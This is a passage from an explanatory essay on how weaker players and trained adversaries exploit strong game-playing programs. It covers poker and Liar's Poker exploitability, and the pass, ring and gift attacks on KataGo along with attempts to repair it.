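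Later no-limit programs are much better. Libratus defeated top professionals, and DeepStack's developers reported in 2017 that local best response lost money against it. Both programs work out parts of their strategy during play instead of relying entirely on a simplified game solved in advance. Although local best response can reveal serious flaws, beating it doesn't prove that a program is close to equilibrium. When Lisý and Bowling limited local best response to the four actions their last bot had planned for, it lost 536 mbb a hand, although a true best response with the same four actions would have won 90.

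### Liar's Poker and Pokémon

When researchers can't calculate a best response, they can train an agent to approximate one, as they have also done against Go programs. The result is again a lower bound on exploitability, because a better exploiter might win more.

Dewey and colleagues measured how exploitable Solly was at different stages of its training in Liar's Poker. In this game, players hold hidden digits and make rising bids on how many times a digit appears across all the hands. When everyone else challenges a bid, the bidder wins a point from each opponent if the bid was right and loses a point to each if it was wrong. In the three-player version, the exploiter faced two fixed copies of Solly. It averaged about 1 point a round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. Winning every round with a successful bid would have earned it 2 points a round.

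Solly had become harder to exploit, though not impossible. The exploiter was a small neural network trained for a million steps, while Solly had trained on billions of hands. A network with layers four times as large did no better. Some of Solly's flaws may have become harder to find instead of disappearing, but that protects it nearly as well against a weaker opponent. In the two-player version, a trained exploiter won 56% of 1,000 hands. Veteran Wall Street players won 52% of 100 hands, too few to show whether they were better than Solly.

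The Pokémon agents in *VGC-Bench* show no such protection, and trained exploiters learned to beat them almost every time. Each exploiter began as a copy of an agent that had learned only by imitating human games. In the simplest setting, where every player used the same team, this imitator had won only 4 of 100 games against the exploiter's eventual target. The exploiter reversed that result after three million training steps.

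The same agent had the highest rating in its group, yet lost 83 of 100 games to an agent not trained specifically to beat it. That agent lost 62 of 100 to a third, which lost 83 of 100 to the top-rated one. Loops like this, in which each agent loses to the next, became less common as the agents learned to use more teams, but the trained exploiters did no worse.

Solly may have done better because its game is far smaller and because Dewey and colleagues used a training method designed to approach equilibrium in two-player games, though the method isn't guaranteed to do so with three players. Pokémon players have about 10^139 possible teams, and *VGC-Bench* found that its agents got worse with any one team as they learned to use more of them. A win rate of 100% also doesn't show that the exploiters were weaker players overall, since after three million steps they may have become strong against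 other opponents too.

### The risk in exploiting weaker players

A strong player with an equilibrium strategy can always avoid the risk of being exploited by sticking to it, but may give up winnings by doing so. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy wins nothing on average against someone who always plays rock. To profit from that habit, the strong player has to leave equilibrium, and the weaker player may be expecting this and ready to exploit it.

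Suppose an opponent plays rock for 50 rounds while the stronger player uses the even mixture. The opponent loses nothing on average, since every move averages zero against that mixture. Once the stronger player switches to paper, the opponent plays scissors and wins a point a round until the stronger player notices. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) discusses this danger, which researchers call being taught and exploited. A weaker opponent can do this if it understands how the stronger player learns.

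Programs that try to exploit their opponents can win much more than cautious ones. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained a poker program to read all its earlier hands against the same opponent. Its training partners included strong programs, its own past versions, and simple players with obvious faults, such as raising almost every time. In Leduc hold'em, a very small poker game, it won 1.10 big blinds a hand against the simple players it had trained with and 1.16 against new ones. When Murgoci and colleagues hid the earlier hands, its winnings fell to 0.54 and 0.52.

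It also came close to breaking even against an equilibrium strategy. Murgoci and colleagues take this as evidence that exploiting weak players had not made it a weak player itself, but an equilibrium strategy doesn't try to exploit mistakes. The older limit programs lost little to Cepheus even though they could be exploited for hundreds of mbb a hand. A better test would use an opponent that plays recklessly until the program adapts and then changes strategy. One test opponent did switch between reckless play and constant folding, but it did so every 50 hands regardless of what the program was doing. Murgoci and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separately measure how well the program copes with opponents that change strategy.

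### Gambling only with what the opponent has given away

*Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012) gives a method for exploiting some opponents while keeping the equilibrium guarantee. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that this was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023). The method depends on "gifts", mistakes that reduce the opponent's expected payoff even against an equilibrium strategy. The player keeps a running total of the value of these gifts and deviates from equilibrium only when the total covers the most it could lose by deviating.

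Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because no move loses on average to the even mixture. The method would therefore never depart from that mixture, even against someone who always played rock. But suppose the opponent can also forfeit a round, which gives the other player a point:

1. The stronger player starts with a total of zero and plays the even mixture.
2. The opponent forfeits once, and the total rises to 1.
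3. The stronger player suspects a preference for rock. "Always paper" risks at most 1 point a round, so it can now afford to try it.
4. If the opponent plays rock, the total rises to 2. If the opponent plays scissors, it falls to zero and the stronger player returns to the even mixture.

The opponent can still pretend to be weak, but it must first lose at least as much as it later wins this way. The total counts what the player's strategy earns on average against the opponent's move, so a lucky random choice by the player doesn't count as a gift. In poker, where some cards may stay hidden, the method assumes the opponent used the most damaging strategy consistent with the observed play.

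This protection requires an exact equilibrium strategy to fall back on, which nobody has for no-limit poker. Jeary and Turrini adapt the method to approximate strategies, but with a weaker guarantee that the player will do no worse on average than its starting strategy would against the best response to that strategy. For a bot like Act1, that would still allow a loss of more than three big blinds a hand.

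Another approach is to accept a limited risk from the start. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) tests a method that limits how exploitable a player can become, with the limit set at 0.15 units a hand in the experiments. A best response would win between 0.20 and 1.84 units a hand against some of the test opponents, even though they made no single obvious blunder. The possible gain can therefore be much larger than the risk. But if the player stayed at its limit for an 800-hand match, a deceptive opponent that always found the best response could win 120 units on average.

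## How weak programs beat superhuman Go programs

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so it has an equilibrium strategy. But with about 10^172 possible positions, nobody can calculate that strategy or measure exactly how far a program falls short of it. The best Go programs instead learn by playing copies of themselves, and they have beaten top professionals since 2016. In 2022, Wang and colleagues trained a program that loses to beginners but wins most of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They reported their fullest results in 2023.

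### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills the last of them captures the group. At the end, each player scores a point for every stone on the board and every empty point they surround. White gets a few extra points to make up for moving second.

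KataGo combines a neural network with a search. Wu (2019) explains in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* that the network has two main outputs, which researchers often call the policy network and the value network. The policy network gives each legal move a probability, a quick judgement of how promising the move is. The value network estimates who will win from the current position.

The search then looks ahead, adding one position at a time to a tree of possible continuations. To decide where to look next, it starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest score:

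score = V + 1.1 × P × √N / (1 + n)

V is the average value of the positions examined so far after the move, and P is the move's probability from the policy network. The search has tried the move n times, out of N tries across all moves from the same position. When the search ends, KataGo usually plays the move it has tried most often.

The formula makes the search efficient but dependent on the network. Suppose there are only two moves, A and B. The policy network gives A a probability of 99% and B a probability of 1%, and the search gives A a value of 0.5 and B a starting value of 0.4. The search will try A about 240 times before it tries B once. If the right plan needs several unlikely moves in a row, finding it can take vastly longer. The search also relies on the value network's estimate at the end of each line. If that network misjudges a whole class of positions, looking at more of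 them doesn't help until the search gets far enough to reach the consequences on the board.

KataGo learns from self-play, starting with random moves and no human games. The policy network learns to predict which moves the search will favour, and the value network learns to predict who will win. Better networks improve the search, which gives the networks better examples to learn from. In Wu's original training run, KataGo played 4.2 million games in 19 days and overtook Facebook's ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. Volunteers later contributed computing power to continue training. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had learned from about 57 million games.

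### Why self-play seemed likely to remove exploits

A program that trains against itself always faces an opponent that is just as good and is trying to win. If one copy finds a trick that works, the other starts losing and learns to avoid it. Researchers have proved that some idealised forms of self-play converge to an equilibrium strategy. The spinning-top hypothesis of Czarnecki and colleagues also suggests that the rock-paper-scissors loops that can trap self-play are rare among very strong players.

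Wang and colleagues chose KataGo partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. They knew it must have some weaknesses, since perfect play in Go is infeasible, but they expected self-play to have exposed the easy ones.

They also estimated KataGo's strength. Without search, it played like a weak professional, with a rating of about 2,738 on a scale where the best human had 3,845. With 8 visits per move, its rating was about 3,063, enough to rank in the world's top 500. It became superhuman somewhere above 128 visits. With 512 visits, its rating was about 4,500, roughly 655 points above the best human, and a lead of that size means winning about 98% of games.

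These estimates come from a chain of matches between programs, anchored to ELF OpenGo's 20 wins in 20 games against four leading professionals. They assume that a program's advantages over different opponents add up consistently. This assumption is reasonable for ordinary opponents but fails against an opponent that uses an exploit.

### Training a program to beat one opponent

The adversary that Wang and colleagues trained could only place stones or pass, like any other player. But during training and play, it could run KataGo's network on any position and use the output, though it had no access to the network's weights, the numbers that determine how the network behaves. Anyone who can run a copy of a program has this much access. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, which did not learn from its losses.

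They started with KataGo's own training method and changed three things:

- The adversary played against KataGo instead of a copy of itself, and learned only from its own moves. Learning from KataGo's moves would have taught it to imitate KataGo.
- Its search used KataGo's policy network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary Go program assumes that its opponent would choose moves the way it does, which would have been badly wrong here.
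- It faced a series of stronger and stronger opponents, moving up whenever its win rate passed a threshold.

The prediction method needed little compute, but it treated KataGo as if it played without searching. A more accurate version ran KataGo's full search at each predicted reply, which multiplied the compute needed by the number of visits KataGo used. Wang and colleagues therefore used the more accurate version only in some tests.

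The adversary needed the graded series because its network started with random weights. An untrained player loses almost every game to KataGo, so it would have learned very little from wins and losses alone. The most successful adversary went through 28 stages. It began against an early version of KataGo that didn't search, worked up to the latest version, and then faced that version with increasing amounts of search, ending at 131,072 visits. KataGo's training method also helped. It trains the network to predict the score and who will own each point on the board, so the network can learn even from lost games.

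The adversary's network was much smaller than KataGo's, and evaluating a position with it took about a forty-eighth of the computation.

### The pass attack

The first weakness the method found involved the end of the game. A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. Human players then agree on which stones are "dead", meaning the opponent could certainly capture them if play continued, and remove them before counting. The computer rules KataGo was using involve no such agreement and remove only stones that a simple algorithm can prove are dead. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour.

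The adversary took one corner, let KataGo have the rest of the board, and then scattered a few stones across KataGo's area. KataGo could easily have captured them, but it passed instead while apparently far ahead. The adversary passed too, which ended the game. KataGo's area touched stones of both colours, so it counted for neither player, and the adversary won with its corner.

When KataGo played without search, this attack worked in 1,047 of 1,048 games. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move in each game, its value network estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted that KataGo would win by about 135 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by about 86.

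*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* reports that some Go players doubted this was a real exploit, because KataGo would have won under human rules. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these computer rules more than any others, and that they had turned off its optional settings for human-style play. So KataGo made a real mistake in the game it was playing.

The pass attack is weak evidence about superhuman play. It won only 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits. With more accurate predictions of KataGo's replies, it won 88% at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and it stopped working at 32. Without search, KataGo was also weak against much cruder tricks. An older version that didn't search and could pass at any time lost every game to a program that played random legal moves.

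### The cyclic attack

To block the pass attack, Wang and colleagues added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change. They then repeated the training against this version. The new adversary found a much more serious weakness, which it could also use against KataGo without the rule.

The attack works like this:

1. The adversary places a small group of stones in an area that KataGo controls.
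2. KataGo surrounds the small group, and KataGo's surrounding stones join up into a closed ring.
3. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, so KataGo plays elsewhere instead of defending it.
5. The adversary fills the ring's last liberties and captures it, which is usually enough to win the game.

In one game that the team's Go expert analysed, KataGo was using 1,600 visits and rated its chance of winning above 90% before the tenth move. The adversary placed its small group around move 20 and began to surround KataGo's stones around move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin, but it played elsewhere and lost. The expert judged that the saving moves would be trivial for any human of KataGo's normal strength, and that even someone who had played for only a few months might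 find them.

In a typical loss, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture, when it was too late to save the ring.

These are the adversary's results against KataGo without the passing rule. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
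| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two figures are rough, because 50 games leave a wide margin of error. The true win rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%. Even 58% is far more than a beginner-level player would be expected to win against a program that was superhuman with a few hundred visits.

Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, mostly because it had to play against versions of KataGo that searched a great deal. The adversary played only about a million games, less than 2% as many as KataGo. An earlier version, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits and the passing rule.

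### Why thinking longer didn't save KataGo

With unlimited search, KataGo would examine every possible continuation and never make a mistake, so enough additional search should help. The adversary's win rates in the table fall as KataGo searches more, which suggests that it does. But they could also fall because the adversary predicts KataGo's replies less accurately.

To test this more directly, the Go expert took ten games that KataGo had lost to an earlier adversary and identified the last position in each from which it could still have won. Wang and colleagues then had KataGo search those positions for longer. With the original 1,600 visits, it chose a losing move in all ten. With 50,000 visits, it found a winning move in five, and with 500,000 in eight.

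The earlier adversary had trained only against versions of KataGo that used up to 256 visits. A later adversary, trained against versions that searched more, set traps that took more moves to close. In games it won against KataGo with 10 million visits, the fastest capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save itself, up from 6.4 in the games the earlier adversary had won. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that the later adversary had won against KataGo with a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits on each. It chose a losing move every time.

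A stronger search made KataGo harder to exploit, but the adversary could adapt with less compute than KataGo needed to search further. At ten million visits, KataGo takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. The adversary gained nothing from searching beyond 600 visits, so its success didn't depend on looking further ahead than KataGo.

### A weaker player who wins by knowing where to look

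The adversary was a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also put it on a public Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It was at some disadvantage against people because its search predicted that they would play like KataGo. But Wang and colleagues doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the attack worked less well even on some other versions of KataGo.

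One of those versions was very early and much weaker. As the adversary got better at beating the strongest version, it won less often against the early one. The expert attributes this to the many unnecessary defensive moves that the early version played when ahead, as human beginners do. Some of these happened to save the ring, whereas the stronger version ignored the area and played wherever it seemed to gain more points. So greater skill had made KataGo more vulnerable to this attack, although other attacks worked on the early version.

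The expert, Kellin Pelrine, then carried out the attack by hand and won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program on the same public server. Pelrine also won when the program started with nine extra stones on the board, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move, far more than they need to be superhuman.

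Pelrine was a strong player by human standards. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a blog post from February 2023, puts Pelrine at about the level of an international master in chess and says ordinary readers probably couldn't repeat the feat. The post suggests building a small group inside the program's territory with just enough room to survive, letting the program surround it, and then loosely surrounding the stones that encircle it. The attacker may seem to have too few liberties to win the race to capture, but the program will usually waste its turns elsewhere.

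Using the exploit was much easier than finding it. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many amateurs and professionals had used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had used either attack before. One commenter on the post objected that calling this a human victory is misleading, because people only carried out a plan that a computer had used a lot of computation to find. The post's author compared it to preparing for a chess match with help from a computer or a friend, where the person who plays the moves still gets the win.

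A person with no access to KataGo might never have found its weakness. But once somebody had found it, others could learn about it from game records and exploit it without special equipment. For a stronger agent with many opponents, the relevant risk is that any one of them finds a weakness and tells the rest.

### The same weakness in other programs

The attack sometimes worked against Go programs other than KataGo, which suggests that it didn't depend on some oddity in KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested the adversary against two programs it had never trained against, both set to play at a superhuman level. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%).

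These rates are low, but a beginner would normally win none of these games. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers calculated that a player who beat the world's top-ranked human 3.5% of the time would rank among the top 250 human players. The adversary also used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, so the opponents often replied differently from how it had planned.

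People were better at adapting the attack. Pelrine used it to beat Leela Zero, and other players used it to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. Wu gave test positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and reported that all three badly misjudged ring-shaped groups, as KataGo did. Several programs therefore shared the weakness, so an attacker could learn the attack on a freely available program and use it against one that was not available.

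At about the same time, Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind attacked a copy of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo and the others had adopted. They also trained an exploiter that used its opponent's network to predict replies, and gradually increased how much the opponent searched. Wang and colleagues report that this exploiter won 90% of games when AlphaZero did not search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

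AlphaZero's strength at that setting is uncertain because it was private and had never played a person or KataGo. Wang and colleagues compared it with other programs, and their estimates ranged from the level of the world's top 300 players to slightly better than any human. The AlphaZero result is therefore weaker evidence about superhuman play than the attack on KataGo.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* argues that two teams finding different exploits in different programs is strong evidence that AlphaZero's approach is "intrinsically vulnerable". The result from Timbers and colleagues at DeepMind supports the idea that KataGo wasn't an exception. But they said very little about how their exploiter won at Go, so it is hard to tell how different the two exploits were.

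### Why the ring goes unnoticed

Several programs shared the weakness, so the cause was probably something they had in common. All of them used convolutional neural networks and had learned by AlphaZero-style self-play.

Wu's explanation, in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, starts with how a convolutional network processes the board. It works in layers, and in each layer a point receives information mainly from its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass totals along the stones. A stone might receive a count of three from its east side, add one liberty of its own, and pass a count of four to the west.

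This way of counting works when the group is a line or has branches, because each total eventually reaches an end. In a ring, the totals can keep going round. If a ring has six liberties, a count that goes round twice comes to 12, and the group looks much safer than it is. Wu compares this to a common programming mistake, where code that explores a network doesn't record where it has already been, so it fails when the connections form a loop.

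Counting correctly in a ring would need a more complicated method, and training rarely required one. Wu estimated that large rings that are not already safe for other reasons appear in fewer than 0.1% of games. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, but less sure of its details.

There is good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. Wu found that KataGo judged a position normally once he edited it to break the ring, even when he kept the inner group surrounded. Wang and colleagues got similar results by changing the colour of a single stone, which barely affected the score and did not change any group's true status. They also found that the network's internal activity in the two cases was similar in the earlier layers but very different in a few parts of the 26th layer.

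The blog post's author doubted that miscounted liberties were the full explanation, because KataGo could solve simpler problems in which a group had liberties inside it. Wu replied that this supported his own view, since KataGo handled such problems well until they involved a large ring.

Another explanation is that the weakness comes mostly from self-play. KataGo learned from positions that arose when two copies of it played each other. Neither copy tended to build and attack large rings, so neither had to learn how to judge them. The pass attack fits this explanation because it involves a different mistake, in another kind of position that KataGo would rarely have met against itself. The adversary, which used the same type of network, judged the final positions of those games almost perfectly. It predicted that it would win 98.6% of the games and won 98.8%.

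The adversary's estimates in games with rings also changed more gradually than KataGo's and were less overconfident. This suggests a convolutional network can learn to judge these positions better if it sees enough of them. But the adversary sometimes missed chances to capture a ring, and Wang and colleagues thought it might not be completely immune to KataGo's error.

These explanations are compatible. The network type could make one particular mistake easy to learn, and self-play could then fail to correct it because the mistake almost never led to a loss. On the evidence available in 2023, the two causes together explained more than either alone. When Wu made these comments, nobody he knew had tried another common network type in Go, and he had no idea whether it would do better, though other researchers later tested this.

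### Were the programs ever superhuman?

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* responds to these results by arguing that a program is not superhuman if strong amateurs can reliably beat it. Its author had been certain that the best programs understood Go's basic ideas, such as liberties and live groups, because there are so few of them. But KataGo had apparently learned only approximations of these ideas, which worked in almost every training game.

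Some readers thought the title was overstated, since KataGo still beat every professional who played normally. The post's author had at first made an even stronger claim, that Go had become "unsolved", but commenters pointed out that it had never been solved. In game theory, solving a game means working out the result of perfect play, which nobody has done for Go on a full-sized board.

Part of this dispute is only about the word "superhuman". KataGo was superhuman in average play but far worse than human beginners at defending a ring of stones, and neither side disputes the results behind those descriptions.

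However, the definition of "superhuman" affects what the results can show about more capable agents. If it means that no human can beat the program by any method, superhuman programs are safe from human exploiters by definition, and we learn nothing about whether greater skill makes a program safe. The label would also be very hard to apply. Before 2022, KataGo's record against people gave no sign that it fell short of this standard, and only a dedicated search for weaknesses showed that it did.

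If "superhuman" instead describes how well a program does against ordinary opponents, KataGo clearly qualified, and the results contradict the general claim that a large enough lead in skill protects a player from exploitation by weaker ones. They don't contradict Yudkowsky's narrower claim about agents that can follow any line of thought their opponents can. KataGo could not reason about rings as a person can, consider why an opponent was making such odd moves, or change its play after losing the same way 14 times.

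## Whether the Go programs could be repaired

KataGo can't learn from a defeat during play, but its developers can retrain it. Wu began retraining it in December 2022, after Wang and colleagues found the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues later tested this repair and tried two others. Each repaired program won nearly all its games against the original adversary, but new adversaries beat all three, mostly with variants of the ring attack.

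Tseng and colleagues had expected Go to be a favourable case, because KataGo was already strong and its opponents had few options. A Go program does not have to play worse against ordinary opponents to resist adversaries. People also understood the flaw well enough to teach a novice how to defend against it.

### Three tests of robustness

Tseng and colleagues test for human robustness by imagining an observer who knows how the game will go and can hand any decision to a player of ordinary skill, without giving any hint about what comes next. The program fails if that player would reliably and deliberately save a game that the program loses. The save must be deliberate because some beginners rush to capture stones that are already lost, which can block an attack by luck.

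Another test measures how much computation it takes to train an adversary that beats the program at a given rate and uses no more computation per move than the program does. A copy of the program would win half its games, so an adversary with a 50% win rate never needs more training computation than the program did. A program does well on this test only if every successful adversary needs nearly that much or more. Researchers can measure the computation used to train a particular adversary, but they can't rule out that another would need less.

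The last test is whether the program can overcome its flaws by searching more. Extra search helps against almost any opponent, so Tseng and colleagues compare how quickly it improves the program's results against an adversary with how quickly it improves them against a copy of the program that always uses 512 visits. The program does badly on this test if it needs more search to beat the adversary than to beat the copy.

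### Training on hand-made positions

To repair KataGo, Wu began in December 2022 to start 0.08% of its self-play training games from hand-written positions based on the ring attack. People playing online then found other versions of the attack, and adding these raised the share to a few tenths of a percent.

The original adversary stopped winning. But Wang and colleagues trained it further against a repaired network from May 2023, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues then attacked the strongest network from December 2023, which had received over three times as much of the new training. They trained the adversary for several months, switching to newer KataGo networks as they came out, and its win rate reached 65%. This adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original had varied the shape. Tseng and colleagues suspect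 the repair had blocked many versions of the attack, leaving only narrower ones.

They also looked for a different kind of flaw, by starting from an early copy of the adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings. This produced the "gift" attack:

1. The adversary sets up a position in which KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones.
2. KataGo needs to capture one stone in return.
3. That capture would recreate an earlier board position, which the "superko" rule forbids.
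4. A group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead now survives, which is disastrous for KataGo.

The gift attack won 91% of games against KataGo using 512 visits, although this network is superhuman with only 64. Training the adversary took about 6% of the computation used to train KataGo. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids, and the gift would gain KataGo nothing even without superko.

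In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of this research, Wu suggests that the network has overgeneralised from ordinary games, where superko almost never affects the right move and similar shapes are harmless. When he changed the superko rule in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same. The blind spot is only two or three moves deep, so a longer search finds it fairly easily.

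In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the narrow ring attack's win rate had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attack lost all 200 test games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary against the May network. It learned to build a larger, elongated ring and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

This last stage of the adversary's training took 293 GPU-days, where a GPU-day is one graphics processor of a standard type running for a day. KataGo's training had taken about 41,500. Including all the training inherited from earlier versions, the adversary had used about 9% as much computation as KataGo. Its win rate was still rising when Tseng and colleagues stopped training it.

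Pelrine could still beat the December 2023 network by hand. He won on his third attempt with the larger ring when the network used 4,096 visits, but needed more than 20 attempts with the narrower version when it used 512. He could carry out the gift attack only when KataGo didn't search, because the trap requires KataGo to search the area enough to offer the gift but not enough to see what follows. The repair therefore made some attacks, but not all, much harder for a person to copy.

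### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu was trying to make KataGo stronger overall, so he devoted only a small part of its training to the ring attack. Tseng and colleagues gave robustness more priority. They started with the 2022 version of KataGo and the original adversary and trained the two in turn. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. The adversary then trained against the improved KataGo.

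After nine rounds, KataGo could beat all the adversaries it had trained against, usually losing no more than a few percent of games when it searched a reasonable amount. It rarely won every game, even though these adversaries were poor players. A ninth adversary, which it had not trained against, won 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. All nine adversaries attacked rings, but they varied the ring's size and position and the stones inside it.

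Training against a series of related adversaries might teach a program to beat only those adversaries. To check this, Tseng and colleagues trained two more adversaries without using any of the intermediate versions of KataGo. Both still learned to attack rings. One began by passing for several turns, and won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits. The other won 81% with a more complicated trap. It led KataGo to join its ring with connections that are normally strong, then threatened to cut one. KataGo protected the connection when it should have captured one of the many loose stones nearby, and lost the whole ring.

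When KataGo searched more, at 4,096 visits, the two attacks won only 5% and 4% of games. The unrepaired program lost 97% of games to the original adversary at the same setting. But the ninth adversary's results show that serious flaws remained even at high levels of search.

The repaired program also became somewhat weaker in ordinary play, though it was still far stronger than any person. At 4,096 visits, it lost 66% of its games to the 2022 version, a difference of about 107 rating points.

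The ninth adversary also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the separately repaired network from December 2023, although it had never trained against that network. The two repairs had evidently left some of the same weaknesses.

### A different kind of network

Wu theorized that rings confuse convolutional networks because these networks process the board locally. Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which divides the board into small patches and lets information pass directly between any two of them. If local processing were the main cause, the transformer should have judged rings much better.

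The researchers trained the program from scratch through self-play for 563 GPU-days, using less than 3% of the computation used for the 2022 version of KataGo. It needed more search than KataGo to play well, but at 32,768 visits they estimated its rating at 3,863, just below the highest rating any person had reached. With 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits, without having trained against it. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program by hand at that setting, and found this attack easier than the others he copied.

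Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the flaw. A much deeper transformer might still do better, but the program misjudged rings even on small boards, where the whole position should be easier to process. On an 11-by-11 board, the researchers built a position that Black was winning. With 512 visits, the program gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 1.7%.

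As the transformer program became stronger with training, it also became easier for the original adversary to beat. A small convolutional program trained in the same way showed the same pattern but became vulnerable at a lower level of skill. These results are evidence against the idea that exploits fade steadily as capability rises, but they cover only programs up to about the level of the best human players.

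### How much the repairs helped

This table shows the new adversaries' win rates by the number of visits the defended program used. The adversaries always used 600 visits. The last column compares the computation used to train each adversary, including its earlier versions, with that used to train the program it attacked. A dash means that Tseng and colleagues list no exact figure.

| Defended program | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Adversary's training cost |
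|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, unrepaired | Original ring | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Narrow ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth adversary | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Ring with loose stones | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
| After nine rounds | Ring after passing | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
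| Vision transformer | Retrained ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The 10% figure for the original attack is lower than the 14% Wang and colleagues reported, because Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo took more compute to train.

All the repaired programs fail the test of human robustness, because an amateur could escape the ring attacks in the table, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring, and could avoid the gift attack by not offering the gift.

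The repaired versions of KataGo also do badly when judged by training compute, since every successful adversary used far less than the program it beat. The transformer program's adversary, by contrast, had used more than four times as much compute as the program, mostly to learn the original attack on KataGo. Retraining that adversary took 409 GPU-days, about 73% of the compute used to train the program. The result shows that a transformer can have the flaw, but not that finding it from scratch takes little compute.

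More search made the repaired programs safer, and it worked well against the gift attack and the two separately trained ring attacks. But against the strongest ring adversary for each defence, the program still needed more extra search than it would have needed to beat a copy of itself. The adversaries in the 512-visit column had slightly more visits than their opponents, but this doesn't explain their wins, because they still won between 55% and 91% of games with only 64 visits.

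It is also hard to tell when an adversary has reached its limit. The original adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days, then suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. An attack that has stalled at 4% may be close to a breakthrough or may never improve, so its failure so far doesn't show that the program is safe.

### Why the repairs did not cover new attacks

The ring attacks are much the same to a person, so someone who could stop one could almost certainly stop the others. KataGo seems to have learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea.

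Wu argues in the comments on *Beyond the Board* that fights involving rings vary enormously. The ring can be large or small and may enclose an empty space of its own. The group inside it may be alive, dead or undecided, and nearby groups can have different numbers of liberties. Ordinary fights are just as varied, but self-play produces enough of them for KataGo to learn them well. Self-play produces few rings, and what KataGo learns from other fights doesn't transfer well enough to fights with rings. An adversary soon finds one kind that KataGo misjudges and has little incentive to find others, so training against that adversary corrects only a small part of the problem.

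Repairing a known flaw took relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to resist each adversary took 282 GPU-days, while training the new adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. If there were only a few possible attacks, the defender would soon run out of flaws to fix. Tseng and colleagues think that training against enough different attacks might still produce a fully robust program, but finding those attacks used far more compute than any other part of their method.

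This approach does fix some flaws. Early versions of KataGo misplayed a notoriously difficult opening called the Flying Dagger, and adding positions from it to the training games eventually fixed the problem. The transformer program trained without those positions, and it lost one of its games against professionals largely because it misplayed that opening. The repair may have worked better here because a single opening involves far fewer situations than all possible fights over rings.

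Tseng and colleagues argue that raising average skill and adding simple defences will not be enough to make systems robust. They suggest finding more efficient ways to generate varied attacks, and training methods that learn a general lesson from a few examples. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, using methods designed to approach an equilibrium strategy, or updating the program while an adversary is still learning to beat it. They did not test these proposals, so their results don't show that a robust Go program is impossible.

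The results also depend on how KataGo learns. A novice can learn from a short explanation how to defend a ring, but Wu could only give KataGo more examples. A stronger agent that could understand such an explanation and apply it to unfamiliar positions might be much easier to repair.

### KataGo since 2024

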